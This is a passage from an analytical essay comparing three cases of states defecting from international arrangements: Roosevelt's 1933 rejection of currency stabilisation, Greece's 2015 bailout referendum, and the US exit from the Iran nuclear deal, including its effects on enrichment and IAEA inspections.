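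At the end of June the negotiators tried again with something much weaker. The new draft was a joint declaration by the gold countries, Britain and the United States. According to the text in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the countries that had left gold would have agreed to three things:

- They would reaffirm that they ultimately wanted an international standard based on gold, "under proper conditions".
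- They would take effective measures to limit speculation in currencies.
- They would ask their central banks to cooperate in this and, "at the proper time", in restoring the gold standard.

They would do so "without prejudicing their own future ratios in gold". The draft set no exchange rate and no date.

Three of Roosevelt's advisers in the United States, treasury secretary William Woodin, his deputy Dean Acheson and the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended that he approve the currency agreement. They thought it was important to keeping the conference going. Raymond Moley, the assistant secretary of state, whom Roosevelt had sent to London as his go-between, thought the conference could not continue without it. Roosevelt, who was on a sailing holiday, rejected the agreement on 1 July.

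The message his delegation released in London two days later was much harsher than a refusal needed to be. In *Wireless to the London Conference*, Roosevelt (1933) wrote that it would be "a catastrophe amounting to a world tragedy" if the delegates let a temporary currency experiment divert them from their larger task. He argued that a sound economy at home mattered more to a nation's well-being than its exchange rate. He said governments were replacing the "old fetishes of so-called international bankers" with currencies of stable purchasing power. He wanted the dollar to reach a new value soon and then keep the same power to buy goods and pay off debt for a generation.

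Much of this criticism was aimed at the wrong document. Roosevelt objected to a fixed ratio to the pound or the franc "for a month or two", which resembles the plan of 16 June more than the declaration in front of him. He had some reason to distrust the declaration, which was vaguer, because its "effective measures" against speculation could have meant selling gold to support the dollar, and he wrote that this was no time to dissipate gold reserves.

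### Farm prices and debts

American farm prices had fallen by more than half since 1929, while farmers' debts had stayed the same in dollars. A farmer who owed $1,000 could pay it off with 1,000 bushels of wheat at $1 a bushel, but needed 2,500 bushels at 40 cents. Lenders foreclosed on farms, and rural banks failed when their borrowers couldn't repay them.

A falling dollar offered farmers quick relief because world markets set the prices of wheat and cotton. The pound cost about $3.40 in March 1933. At $4.25, wheat sold at the same price in pounds brought an American farmer 25 percent more in dollars, while his mortgage stayed the same. In May Congress had given Roosevelt the power to cut the dollar's gold content by up to half, and many members wanted him to use it. When rumours of a stabilisation deal reached New York in mid-June, stock and commodity prices fell. On 15 June the Treasury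 denied the rumours in its *Statement by the Secretary of the Treasury on Rumors of Currency Stabilization* and said that any agreement would be reached "in Washington, not elsewhere".

The rest of the recovery programme also aimed to raise prices, by paying farmers to grow less and letting industries agree on minimum wages and prices. If American prices rose while the exchange rate stayed fixed, Americans would import more and export less, and the government would have to choose between losing gold and giving up the programme. Washington therefore wanted to see how the programme worked before promising anything abroad, according to a New York Times dispatch of 19 June in Papers Past's *World Conference*. The dispatch also reported widespread disfavour even for a 10 percent tariff cut that American delegates had suggested unofficially. On 2 July the delegation warned Roosevelt that some resolutions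 before the conference seemed to conflict with the recovery measures.

Roosevelt's phrase about bankers also suited an American audience. The Western Mail, a Welsh newspaper, reported in June 1933 that the Midwestern farmer blamed international bankers for everything and cared more about the exposure of J. P. Morgan than about a meeting of foreigners in London.

### The end of the conference

On 3 July the delegation told Roosevelt that people in London had praised the substance of his message but disagreed about what it meant for gold, and that the only general complaint was about its harsh and untimely language. The next day five gold countries and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister and president of the conference, said it was futile to continue. Time reported that the secretariat had warned its stenographers and pages that their jobs might not last the week.

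Cordell Hull, the secretary of state and head of the delegation, persuaded the steering committee to postpone a vote on adjournment. By 6 July most delegates supported carrying on, and Roosevelt sent him a message, "Splendid work. We are all proud of you," which Phillips relayed in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation* (1933). The conference met for three more weeks, then recessed and never reconvened. Eight governments signed an agreement on silver before it broke up, and a wheat agreement followed in August (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*, 1950). A truce on new tariffs, which eight governments had arranged in May, did not last the year. By November the principal powers had denounced it, and parts of the American government wanted to do the same.

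Countries split into monetary blocs. On 8 July the central banks of seven countries, led by France, agreed in Paris on a common fund to defend their currencies, according to a report in Papers Past. The governor of the Bank of France said that they held more than 40 percent of the world's gold. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *Stabilisation* (1933) predicted that Britain would go no further than forming a middle group with the dominions, and the Empire governments did issue their own monetary declaration on 27 July.

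Roosevelt's message hastened this division but did not start it. By 23 May, the head of the Swiss central bank had already talked with his French, Dutch and Belgian counterparts about cooperation among countries with "sound" money, according to a Swiss diplomatic note in Dodis, the archive of Swiss foreign policy documents. Many countries already tied their currencies to the pound.

### Recovery after gold

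American industrial production rose 57 percent between March and July 1933, though it lost part of that gain in the autumn. In *The End of One Big Deflation*, Temin and Wigmore (1988) attribute the turnaround to a change in the whole policy regime. They borrow the idea from Thomas Sargent, who argued that hyperinflations ended once people believed that governments had changed course for good. In 1933 Americans had to stop expecting prices to fall, and the falling dollar was the clearest sign that policy had changed.

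Price expectations affect spending by changing the real cost of borrowing. At 5 percent interest, a borrower who expects prices to fall by 10 percent a year faces a real cost of about 15 percent. If he expects them to rise by 5 percent, the real cost is about zero, and it looks sensible to buy a tractor or a car now.

In 2008, Gauti Eggertsson put this argument into a mathematical model of the economy. In his account, leaving gold mattered, but Roosevelt's announced goal of restoring prices to their level before the slump mattered more, and government deficits made the goal believable. American output grew 39 percent between 1933 and 1937, and in the model most of that growth comes from the change of policy. The result depends on assumptions about how people form expectations. The bank rescue and the farm programme also began in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate from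 those of the policy change.

In 1985 Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared the change in industrial production between 1929 and 1935 in ten European countries with how far each had let its currency fall against gold. Countries that had devalued more had generally recovered more. By 1935 production was above its 1929 level in Britain and Sweden, but more than a fifth below it in France, which was still on gold. The sample was small and the countries differed in other ways, but several of those that left gold early had been forced off by a run, so they were hardly the strongest economies to begin with. Later research has mostly supported the finding that gold transmitted and prolonged the slump. Eichengreen (2002), in *Still Fettered After All These Years*, describes the nearest thing to a consensus as the view that both monetary policy mistakes and the international monetary system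 were to blame.

This is good evidence for leaving gold in April but weaker evidence for the July message, because most of the rise in production came before it. The message pushed the dollar down further, from an average of about $4.14 to the pound in June to about $4.65 in July. The market's reaction to the June rumours suggests that signing even a vague declaration might have revived the expectation of falling prices, though it would not have tied the dollar to anything.

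### The cost to the gold countries

A cheaper dollar hurt the countries that kept their old parities. They lost export sales and had to keep cutting wages and public spending to stay competitive. Eichengreen and Sachs found that one country's devaluation harmed the others on balance. They concluded that this harm did not justify staying on gold, because a wider, coordinated round of devaluations would have hastened recovery everywhere.

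Roosevelt fixed the dollar to gold again in January 1934, at $35 an ounce instead of $20.67, and large amounts of gold flowed into the United States, partly from Europe. Belgium devalued in March 1935. France did not devalue until September 1936, when its government needed a way to do so without provoking retaliation.

The result was the Tripartite Agreement, parallel statements by the American, British and French governments on 25 and 26 September 1936. Britain and the United States accepted the devaluation of the franc, and all three governments promised to avoid competitive depreciation and to consult one another. The statements did not fix exchange rates. Under a follow-up arrangement in October, each treasury would exchange the others' holdings of its currency for gold at a price it could change on 24 hours' notice. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined that autumn.

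Trust returned more slowly. In an account held in FRASER, the online archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, an American official describes his October talks with the head of the Swiss central bank, who wanted the Swiss declaration to include a guarantee of immunity for gold holdings. The official advised him to leave the guarantee out.

The United States changed course sooner on trade. A 1934 law let the president negotiate tariff cuts country by country, and by 1945 it had led to 29 agreements that cut American tariffs by around 45 percent, according to the encyclopedia entry *London Economic Conference of 1933*. American officials who planned the post-war economic order had the London conference's failure in mind.

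### A wrecked chance, or a bad agreement avoided?

Roosevelt's critics probably overrate the conference when they say he threw away the last good opportunity for cooperation before the war. The declaration required little of him, his own advisers wanted it, and it might have given the gold countries enough calm to negotiate on trade. But British agreement to the tariff truce had become entangled with war debts, which the United States would not put on the agenda. Britain was also signing preferential trade deals, and in the conference's first week it told Washington it was leaving a 1927 convention against import and export bans. *‘The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers’* (2008) is similarly cautious, writing that the message "allegedly" doomed the conference and tracing disputes over central bank cooperation to autumn 1932.

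Roosevelt's decision can be defended on the grounds that the agreement would have committed the United States, at least in spirit, to a system that was making the slump worse. The system was indeed making it worse, but this defense somewhat exaggerates the commitment, because he could have signed the declaration and interpreted it loosely. The most avoidable damage came from his tone. Hull had prepared a separate statement of American policy, which Roosevelt had approved, but the delegation released the president's message instead.

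The gold standard of 1933 also does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which all players do worse if they all defect than if they all cooperate. If Eichengreen and Sachs are right, the gold standard's members would have gained by all breaking the rules together and letting prices rise. If so, a defection can damage a regime and hurt its remaining members for a time, yet still be the right policy because the regime does more harm than good. The regime's defenders will see the damage first, since a run on the franc shows up within days and the benefit of ending a deflation takes months to appear.

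By the four tests, Roosevelt's refusal is a poor example of deliberate defection for domestic political gain. The United States depended little on the arrangement he rejected. It was already off gold, and its exports came to only about 3 percent of its output, although cotton growers sold more than half their crop abroad and needed customers who could pay. Roosevelt had alternatives that broke no rule, and his advisers had warned him repeatedly. His own message makes plain that he put the domestic economy first, but the records contain little about votes, and the next congressional elections were 16 months away. He also kept pursuing higher prices long after the conference closed, which suggests conviction, although his offer of a $4.25 ceiling shows that he was more flexible in June than he sounded in July.

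Roosevelt did not break a promise when he rejected the currency agreement in July. In April he and the French envoy, Édouard Herriot, had expressly left definite agreements to the conference (Roosevelt (1933), in *Second Joint Statement with M. Herriot of France*), and the Treasury had said that only Washington could conclude one on currencies. Refusing to join an arrangement disappoints the other governments, but it is not defection under the definition used here. The United States did break a promise on 5 June, a week before the conference opened, when Congress cancelled the clauses in public and private contracts that guaranteed payment in gold, including those in the government's own bonds, some of which foreigners held.

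## Greece, 2015: a referendum against the creditors' terms

In the summer of 2015, the Greek government asked voters to reject its creditors' terms. Unlike the United States in 1933, Greece depended heavily on other governments. The state was running out of cash, and the creditors could force its banks to close within days.

### A state and its banks on official credit

Private investors stopped lending to Greece in 2010. The other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) then lent it money under two bailout programmes, and in return Greece had to cut spending, raise taxes and overhaul its pensions and labour market. The eurozone's finance ministers, who meet as the Eurogroup, decided whether the lending continued. The second programme was due to expire on 30 June 2015.

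The banks depended on official credit too. Eurozone banks normally borrow from the European Central Bank (ECB) against collateral such as government bonds, but in February 2015 the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral. Greek banks turned to emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, known as emergency liquidity assistance, which the ECB could cap. The interest rate was 1.55 percent, compared with 0.05 percent on normal ECB loans, according to *Greece*, the New Bagehot Project's case study of the bank closure. The Bank of Greece's balance sheet for 30 June, which ATHEX Group reproduces, lists €86.8 billion of what must be mainly these emergency loans, more than twice its ordinary lending to banks.

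The banks needed the money because depositors were withdrawing their savings. Many feared that Greece would drop the euro and convert those savings into a weaker currency. Between December 2014 and 28 June 2015 the banks lost €47.6 billion, or 27.5 percent of their deposits, according to European Commission figures cited by the New Bagehot Project. As long as the run lasted, the ECB could shut the banks by refusing to lend more, without withdrawing any existing loans.

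### What Syriza had promised

Syriza, a left-wing party led by Alexis Tsipras, won the January 2015 election by promising to end austerity, and formed a government with the Independent Greeks (ANEL), a small right-wing nationalist party. Tsipras had also promised to keep the euro. If the creditors insisted on austerity, he would have to break one of these promises, and his party disagreed about which. A faction around the energy minister, Panagiotis Lafazanis, was ready to return to a national currency.

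In February the government and the Eurogroup agreed on a framework for further talks, which lasted four months. In a report to parliament and the cabinet on 17 June, the Bank of Greece warned that failure would lead to an "uncontrollable crisis" of default and then exit from the euro (reproduced in Mondo Visione's *The Bank Of Greece Report On Monetary Policy 2014-2015*, 2015). The Bank also wrote that the two sides had apparently compromised on the main conditions, including lower budget surpluses, and that "little ground remains to be covered".

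### From the call to the agreement

A week later the European Commission made what *Non-cooperation by popular vote* (Walter, Dinas and colleagues, 2018) describes as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. According to Tsipras's memoir, *Ithaca*, as printed in *The critical meeting on the referendum* (Tsakiroglou, 2025), he gathered his senior ministers on 26 June and proposed a referendum. Lafazanis welcomed the idea because he thought it would lead to a national currency, and he wanted to take control of the central bank. Nikos Voutsis, another minister, supported a calm and orderly vote that need not lead to a national currency. Panos Kammenos, the leader of ANEL, proposed closing the banks at once. Dimitris Mardas opposed the referendum because he thought Brussels did not understand them.

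Tsipras announced the referendum in the early hours of 27 June and recommended a No. The Eurogroup refused that day to extend the programme. On 28 June the ECB kept the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks at its 26 June level (*ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). That evening the government closed the banks and imposed capital controls, limiting withdrawals and transfers abroad. Depositors could withdraw up to €60 a day per card. They could still pay by card or online within Greece, and some bank branches opened to pay pensions. Even under these limits, depositors withdrew another €2.8 billion before the banks reopened.

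Tsipras asked the other eurozone leaders for a one-month extension and promised to resume talks on 6 July, but Chancellor Angela Merkel quickly refused, according to Fortune (2015). On 30 June Greece became the first developed country to default on the IMF.

On 5 July, 61.3 percent of voters chose No, on a turnout of 62.5 percent. No won in every electoral district, with shares ranging from 51.2 percent in Laconia to 73.8 percent in Chania, according to *Political Party Impacts on Direct Democracy*. The next day the ECB kept its ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks unchanged.

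A week later the eurozone's leaders negotiated through the night. At one point Tsipras walked out and, by his own account in thetimes.gr's *Tsipras on the Political Drama of July 2015* (2025), told his staff, "We are in the drachma right now, guys." On the morning of 13 July, after 17 hours, he accepted terms for a third programme. The Euro Summit statement (2015) required Greece to pass laws on value-added tax and pensions within three days, move state assets into a fund intended to raise €50 billion, and agree relevant bills with the creditors before its parliament saw them. The leaders offered to consider longer repayment periods but ruled out any cut in the face value of the debt.

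Many Greeks considered the July terms harsher than the June offer they had rejected. The two are hard to compare, because the June offer would have extended an old programme by some months and the July terms were for a new three-year one. The final agreement in August even set lower budget targets for 2015 to 2017 than the June offer, mainly because the economy had weakened since June.

Banks reopened on 20 July. The daily €60 limit stayed, though depositors could now carry over unused amounts and withdraw the total at once, according to Reed Smith (2015). Greece lifted the last controls in September 2019.

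### What voters expected

On 4 July, the day before the vote, Walter and colleagues surveyed 989 people by telephone. Of those who had decided, 58 percent intended to vote No, close to the actual result. About 58 percent of all respondents expected a No vote to lead to further negotiations, 27 percent expected it to lead to Greece leaving the euro, and the rest did not know.

These expectations mattered because most people wanted both less austerity and the euro. Three-quarters of respondents, and 61 percent of those voting No, preferred to keep the euro. Among people who wanted the euro, those who expected negotiations were about 38 percentage points more likely to vote No than those with no clear expectation, and those who expected an exit were 23 points less likely. Expectations made much less difference among people who wanted a national currency.

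A Syriza supporter might both vote No and believe the party's assurances, so the researchers also compared people who differed in their expectations but were matched on characteristics such as party, view of the euro, age and occupation. People who expected an exit were still 30 to 32 points less likely to vote No. Matching reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone who had already decided to vote No for other reasons had a motive to believe that it was safe, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the belief or the decision came first.

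The researchers used the bank closure to study how foreign pressure affected the vote. Across 33 published polls, support for Yes was about 10 points higher after the closure than before it, but the banks closed barely two days into the campaign, which left little time to measure support beforehand. In the survey, 12.3 percent of voters said the closure had moved them to Yes and 3.8 percent said it had moved them to No. People who changed their minds because of the closure were less likely to expect new negotiations.

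The creditors' pressure therefore swayed some voters, but too few and too late to change the result. Most No voters did not think they were voting to leave the euro or the EU. A threat of retaliation deters voters only if they believe it before they vote, and Greek ministers were telling the public that the rest of Europe would never risk the euro over Greece.

### Concession or firmness

That claim was plausible because a Greek exit would have hurt the other members. Greece's central bank owed the rest of the euro system €107.7 billion through the system's payments network, and it would probably have defaulted on that debt. Investors might also have bet on which country would leave next. The more damage a member can do by defecting, the easier it is for its leader to tell voters that the others will give in.

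Walter and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for the other members. Conceding preserves most of the benefits of cooperation but rewards the defector and invites imitation. Refusing discourages imitators but leaves everyone worse off in the meantime. Suppose the other members would lose 10 units by conceding and 25 by refusing. Refusal is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least 15 units of expected losses from later concessions, for instance by reducing the chance of another 50-unit demand by 30 percentage points. Nobody in July 2015 could estimate that chance with any confidence.

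Refusing the creditors' terms was expensive. A month before the referendum, a third bailout looked likely to need €30–50 billion, and by 12 July the estimate had risen to €82–86 billion. Because these were loans, the creditors stood to lose much less than the increase, but they were lending more to a borrower in worse condition.

The creditor governments also answered to voters. Spain, Portugal and Ireland had all taken European rescue loans, and all three held elections within the next eight months. Their governments had defended austerity at home and would have looked foolish if Greece had obtained better terms by refusing it. In Spain, Podemos, a new party friendly with Syriza, was campaigning against the same policies. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Euro Summit finds agreement to start negotiations on support programme for Greece* reports that several national parliaments also had to approve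 a new programme before talks could formally start. Some of the creditors' firmness therefore came from domestic politics, and some of their leaders, like Tsipras, gained at home from a hard line.

Stefanie Walter later used surveys to study how voters in the other 27 EU members reacted to Brexit. Voters were less willing to see their own country leave if they thought Britain was doing badly, and more willing if they thought it was doing well. The deterrent effect was stronger overall. The findings support the fear of imitation, though people who already disliked the EU were probably quicker to conclude that Britain was thriving.

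Both sides in Greece could claim they had been right. The No campaign had said that talks would resume and that Greece would keep the euro, and both happened. The Yes campaign had said that the creditors would not reward a No vote, and the creditors conceded very little. The survey researchers made a similar point on the LSE blog that July.

### Mandate, surrender or party management

Tsipras presented the referendum as a way to get better terms with a democratic mandate behind him. In a two-level game analysis, he was trying to prove that Greeks would not ratify the offer. According to To Vima, he calls the creditors' position "a trap" in his book *Ithaca* and writes that he believed a No vote could reopen the negotiations. He published the book ten years after the referendum, while preparing a political comeback, and another To Vima article describes its purpose as vindication.

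Varoufakis (2025), Tsipras's finance minister at the time, claims in *Jacobin's 'On the Legacy of Greece's Oxi Referendum'* that Tsipras hoped to lose so that he could surrender with the voters' permission. Varoufakis resigned after the vote and has his own record to defend. Tsipras campaigned for No, and in his account of the meeting he had offered to resign if he lost, which would have left someone else to sign a deal with the creditors. Kammenos objected, saying "elections, under no circumstances", because the voters "would tear us apart".

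Critics saw the referendum mainly as party management. Taking the June offer to parliament would have required opposition votes and probably split Syriza. A No campaign allowed Lafazanis, who wanted to leave the euro, and ministers who wanted to stay in it to support the same policy for another week. This explanation fits the disagreements at the meeting well. But in July, with the party still divided, Tsipras accepted the creditors' terms and passed them with opposition votes, even though more than 30 Syriza MPs voted against him. If keeping the party together was his overriding aim, he abandoned it quickly. It is at least as likely that he expected the creditors to give way.

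Greece clearly meets the dependence test, one of the four. It also had an option within the rules, since the Bank of Greece thought an agreement was close and parliament did accept harder terms a few weeks later. Tsipras was well informed about the risk. The central bank had warned him in writing, and at the meeting on 26 June Euclid Tsakalotos, who soon became finance minister, discussed capital controls as a real possibility. The evidence is weakest on the test for a domestic motive, where it consists mostly of memoirs and rivals' accusations. No minutes from 2015 show Tsipras weighing his party against the terms.

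It is also not obvious what Greece defected from. Voters rejected an offer, which was no more a defection than Roosevelt's refusal in July 1933. Greece broke a promise when it missed the IMF payment, though by then the state could hardly have paid. The creditors had a stronger case for calling it defection when Greece passed several laws that, in the Euro Summit's view, went against the February agreement.

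The arrangement was not necessarily a good one. The Greek economy had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008, and in an analysis published three days before the vote, the IMF concluded that Greece needed substantial debt relief, which was much of what Tsipras had been arguing.

### What it cost

Estimates of the damage range from about €10 billion to €200 billion. Yannis Stournaras, governor of the Bank of Greece, said €86 billion, according to Naftemporiki. Klaus Regling, head of the eurozone's bailout fund, told Greek television that €100 billion was "a round figure that is probably correct", according to Greek Reporter, and in 2018 gave a range of €86 billion to €200 billion. Thomas Wieser, who had chaired the officials preparing the Eurogroup's meetings, said €200 billion in Naftemporiki's *Wieser*. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, and Berenberg, a bank, estimated €45 billion, or a quarter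 of a year's output, in the Lisbon Council's *Government Tactics Cost the Economy 25 pct of GDP* (2016). The Corner's *Check, Please* put the lost growth alone at about €10 billion.

Stournaras's figure matches the maximum size of the third bailout, and it is a mistake to treat that amount as a cost. Greece has to repay what it borrowed, but much of the loan replaced older debts, and Greece drew only about €62 billion of the amount available.

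Estimates of lost growth depend on what would have happened otherwise. In November 2014 the Commission expected the economy to grow by 2.9 percent in 2015. By July 2015 the creditors feared a fall of up to 4 percent, a difference worth €12.6 billion according to The Fiscal Times' *Counting the cost for Greece and Europe* (2015). Output actually fell by well under 1 percent, which roughly halves the loss. The National Bank of Greece's *Private sector's pre-emptive actions limit the damage from capital controls* (2015) attributes the limited damage to households hoarding cash and firms stocking up on imports before the banks closed.

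Output then hardly changed in 2016, though the Commission had forecast growth of 3.7 percent. That left the economy about 7 percent smaller than forecast, or some €13 billion a year. One year's loss is modest for a crisis of this kind, but if the gap lasted ten years, the total would exceed €100 billion. The large estimates therefore depend on assuming that Greece never caught up and that the 2014 forecasts would have come true, although forecasters had been too optimistic about Greece for years.

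Little of the loss can be due to the referendum itself. Depositors began withdrawing money before Syriza took office and, as in Germany in 1931, most of the money withdrawn had gone before the banks closed. The six months of uncertainty probably did more harm than the final week, and the creditors share responsibility for the closure. Regling, Wieser and Stournaras had all opposed Tsipras in the dispute, which is a reason to treat their figures with some caution.

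### Why Tsipras won again

Tsipras resigned in August after part of Syriza rebelled, and Greece voted on 20 September. Syriza won 35.5 percent, only slightly below its 36.3 percent in January, and renewed its coalition with ANEL. Lafazanis and other rebels ran as a separate party opposed to the bailout. They won just under 3 percent and no seats.

The July survey makes this less surprising. Most No voters wanted to keep the euro, and Tsipras had kept it. He could tell them that he had fought for better terms and failed, while the parties that advised them to accept the creditors' offer had not tried. The main opposition parties had also voted for the new programme, so they could attack him for the damage but hardly promise to undo the terms. Protothema's *11 more years are lost during Tsipras governance* (2015) reports that they campaigned on a cost of about €90 billion, but voters had not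 yet felt most of the new taxes and pension cuts.

Turnout fell from about 64 percent in January to about 57 percent, so some disappointed supporters probably stayed at home. The early election still helped Tsipras, because he faced voters while they remembered his defiance and before they had borne the financial costs of the agreement. Syriza lost office at the next election, in 2019.

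## The United States, 2018: leaving the Iran nuclear deal

In May 2018, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from an agreement that limited Iran's uranium. Greece and its creditors could both count the money they argued about, but other governments relied on inspectors to tell them whether Iran, which had a history of concealed nuclear work, was keeping to the agreement. At the time of the withdrawal, the inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

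### The bargain of 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and unusually close inspection, and the other countries lifted sanctions in return.

The deal's central limits were on uranium enrichment. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by removing the other atoms. They must remove about 809 of the other 993 to reach 3.67 percent, which is enough for power-station fuel, about 988 to reach 60 percent, and about 992 to reach the 90 percent used in bombs. A country with a stock at 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work needed for bomb-grade uranium.

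The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent for fifteen years and limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium for ten years, according to a summary by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. It also capped the stockpile at 300 kg. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, let Iran export any excess in return for natural uranium. The 300 kg limit applied to a uranium compound, so it allowed about 203 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. A bomb requires roughly 25 kg of uranium-235, which American officials estimated Iran would need at least a year to produce.

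The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already checked Iran's declared nuclear material under a permanent safeguards agreement. The deal added the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. It also added monitoring of places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops.

Resolution 2231 also contained a rule, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. Any member of the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. The rule would expire in October 2025.

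Snapback could punish only Iran. If the United States defected, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too.

### A deal the president had to keep endorsing

President Barack Obama concluded the deal on his own authority. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where no Republican backed the deal. The U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015) allowed the deal to start without a vote, but it required the president to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was fully implementing the deal, had corrected any material breach and had done nothing that could significantly advance a weapons programme. He also had to judge whether suspending sanctions was "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

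Countries can stay in most agreements by doing nothing. Trump had promised as a candidate to dismantle the Iran nuclear deal, but as president he was expected to declare four times a year that it was vital to American security.

Trump first certified in April 2017, while his administration was still reviewing its policy. The Washington Examiner's *Getting to No* reconstructs the second deadline, on 17 July, from the accounts of seven people involved. Trump had agreed five days earlier to certify again. On the morning of the deadline, his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, handed him an article by John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, that called for withdrawal, and Trump changed his mind. In the afternoon Senator Tom Cotton argued by speakerphone that certifying meant calling the deal good for national security, which Trump did not believe. Bannon added that Trump had campaigned on tearing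 up the deal and was now endorsing it for the second time. Rex Tillerson and James Mattis, the secretaries of state and defense, warned that a sudden reversal would anger European allies. By evening Trump had given in and agreed to certify.

His advisers realised they could not offer him the same choice again. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, had his staff design an option in which Trump would refuse to certify but stay in the deal while Congress and the Europeans worked on tougher terms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump 'fit' over Iran deal forced aides to scramble* (2017). Trump took that option in October. American law also required him to renew the sanctions waivers every few months. He renewed them in January 2018 but warned that he would leave unless the others agreed to fix the deal. By May, Tillerson and McMaster had gone and Bolton was national security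 adviser.

The certification rule intensified the conflict, but it does not fully explain the exit, because Trump stayed in the deal for another seven months after refusing to certify. The rule may even have delayed his departure by letting him reject the deal publicly without leaving it. The waivers were harder to avoid, since sanctions relief could not continue without his signature.

### Stated reasons and domestic ones

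In his withdrawal speech, *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) complained that the deal's limits expired too soon, so Iran could comply fully and still end up close to a bomb. He said inspectors had no unqualified right to visit military sites. The deal also did nothing about Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, and he argued that sanctions relief had helped pay for both.

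The objection to the expiry dates was serious. Obama had conceded in 2015 that after about thirteen years Iran would need almost no time to produce enough uranium for a bomb. The complaints about missiles and regional conduct were weaker, because the deal was never meant to cover them. They were reasons to seek a second agreement, and it seems unlikely that Iran would become easier to deal with once it was also free to enrich.

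Other evidence points to domestic motives. Vali Nasr, a scholar of the Middle East, told reporters in 2017 that Trump refused to certify the deal for reasons more domestic than international, because he did not want to confirm that any part of Obama's strategy was working. After the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, went to Washington in May 2018 to argue for the deal, the British ambassador, Kim Darroch, wrote in a cable that the administration was acting "seemingly for ideological and personality reasons – it was Obama's deal". Darroch added that it had no strategy for what would follow withdrawal, according to Scroll.in's *US President Donald Trump walked out of Iran nuclear deal*.

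Darroch wrote confidentially and at the time, which makes his cable better evidence than a memoir. But his government had just failed to persuade Trump to stay in the deal, which may have biased his account, and "ideological and personality reasons" are not quite the same as seeking votes. Trump came closer to stating a domestic motive when he said in his own speech, "When I make promises, I keep them."

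### From compliance to 60 percent

Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the exit. In August 2018 the IAEA reported that Iran was within its caps on enrichment and stockpiles, and that inspectors had carried out every inspection they needed, according to NDTV (2018). Iran was waiting to see whether the other members could preserve its trade despite American sanctions, and decided that they could not. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding some limits, and the number of breaches grew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

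Domestic politics in Iran then also worked against the deal. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering higher enrichment and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief resumed. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, a month after Joe Biden took office intending to return to the deal.

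The remaining members had already said they were ready to respond positively to an American return, according to a report to the UN Security Council. Talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. That month, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Its negotiators wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The talks came close to an agreed text in 2022 but stalled that autumn, partly over this demand and partly over an IAEA investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites.

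The uranium figures in the following table are from the IAEA. The 2024 figures come from PBS's *Iran increases its stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons grade levels*, the 2025 figures from a summary of the report by the IAEA (2025), and the 2026 figures from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further. The times are public estimates by American officials.

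| Date | Highest enrichment | Stock at 60% | Total enriched stock | Bombs' worth at 60% | Time to a first bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Within 3.67% | None | Within the cap | 0 | At least a year |
| May 2024 | 60% | 142.1 kg | 6,201 kg | 3 | One or two weeks |
| May 2025 | 60% | Over 400 kg | Over 9,200 kg | 9 | Probably under a week |
| November 2026 | Unknown | 440.9 kg before June 2025, unverified since | Unknown | 10, if intact | Unknown |

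By May 2025 the total stock was about 45 times what the deal allowed. The last column covers only uranium production, and building a weapon would take longer. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs but added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025).

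### What the inspectors lost

Iran had accepted extra inspection as part of the exchange for sanctions relief, so inspection was one of the few things it could withdraw when the relief stopped. After February 2021 the IAEA could no longer verify the total stockpile and had to estimate it, according to a United Nations document (2024). Iran later removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal, and the IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what exists and where it is. Inspectors who return to a centrifuge workshop after several years can count the machines in the building but not those removed while the cameras were off.

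Germany, Russia and the other countries that had kept to the deal lost this information along with the United States, and could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was building.

Inspectors nevertheless continued to visit declared facilities almost daily under the older safeguards agreement until June 2025. That month Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined with strikes on nuclear sites. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment facility at Isfahan on the day the attack began, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, though it later let them into several undamaged ones.

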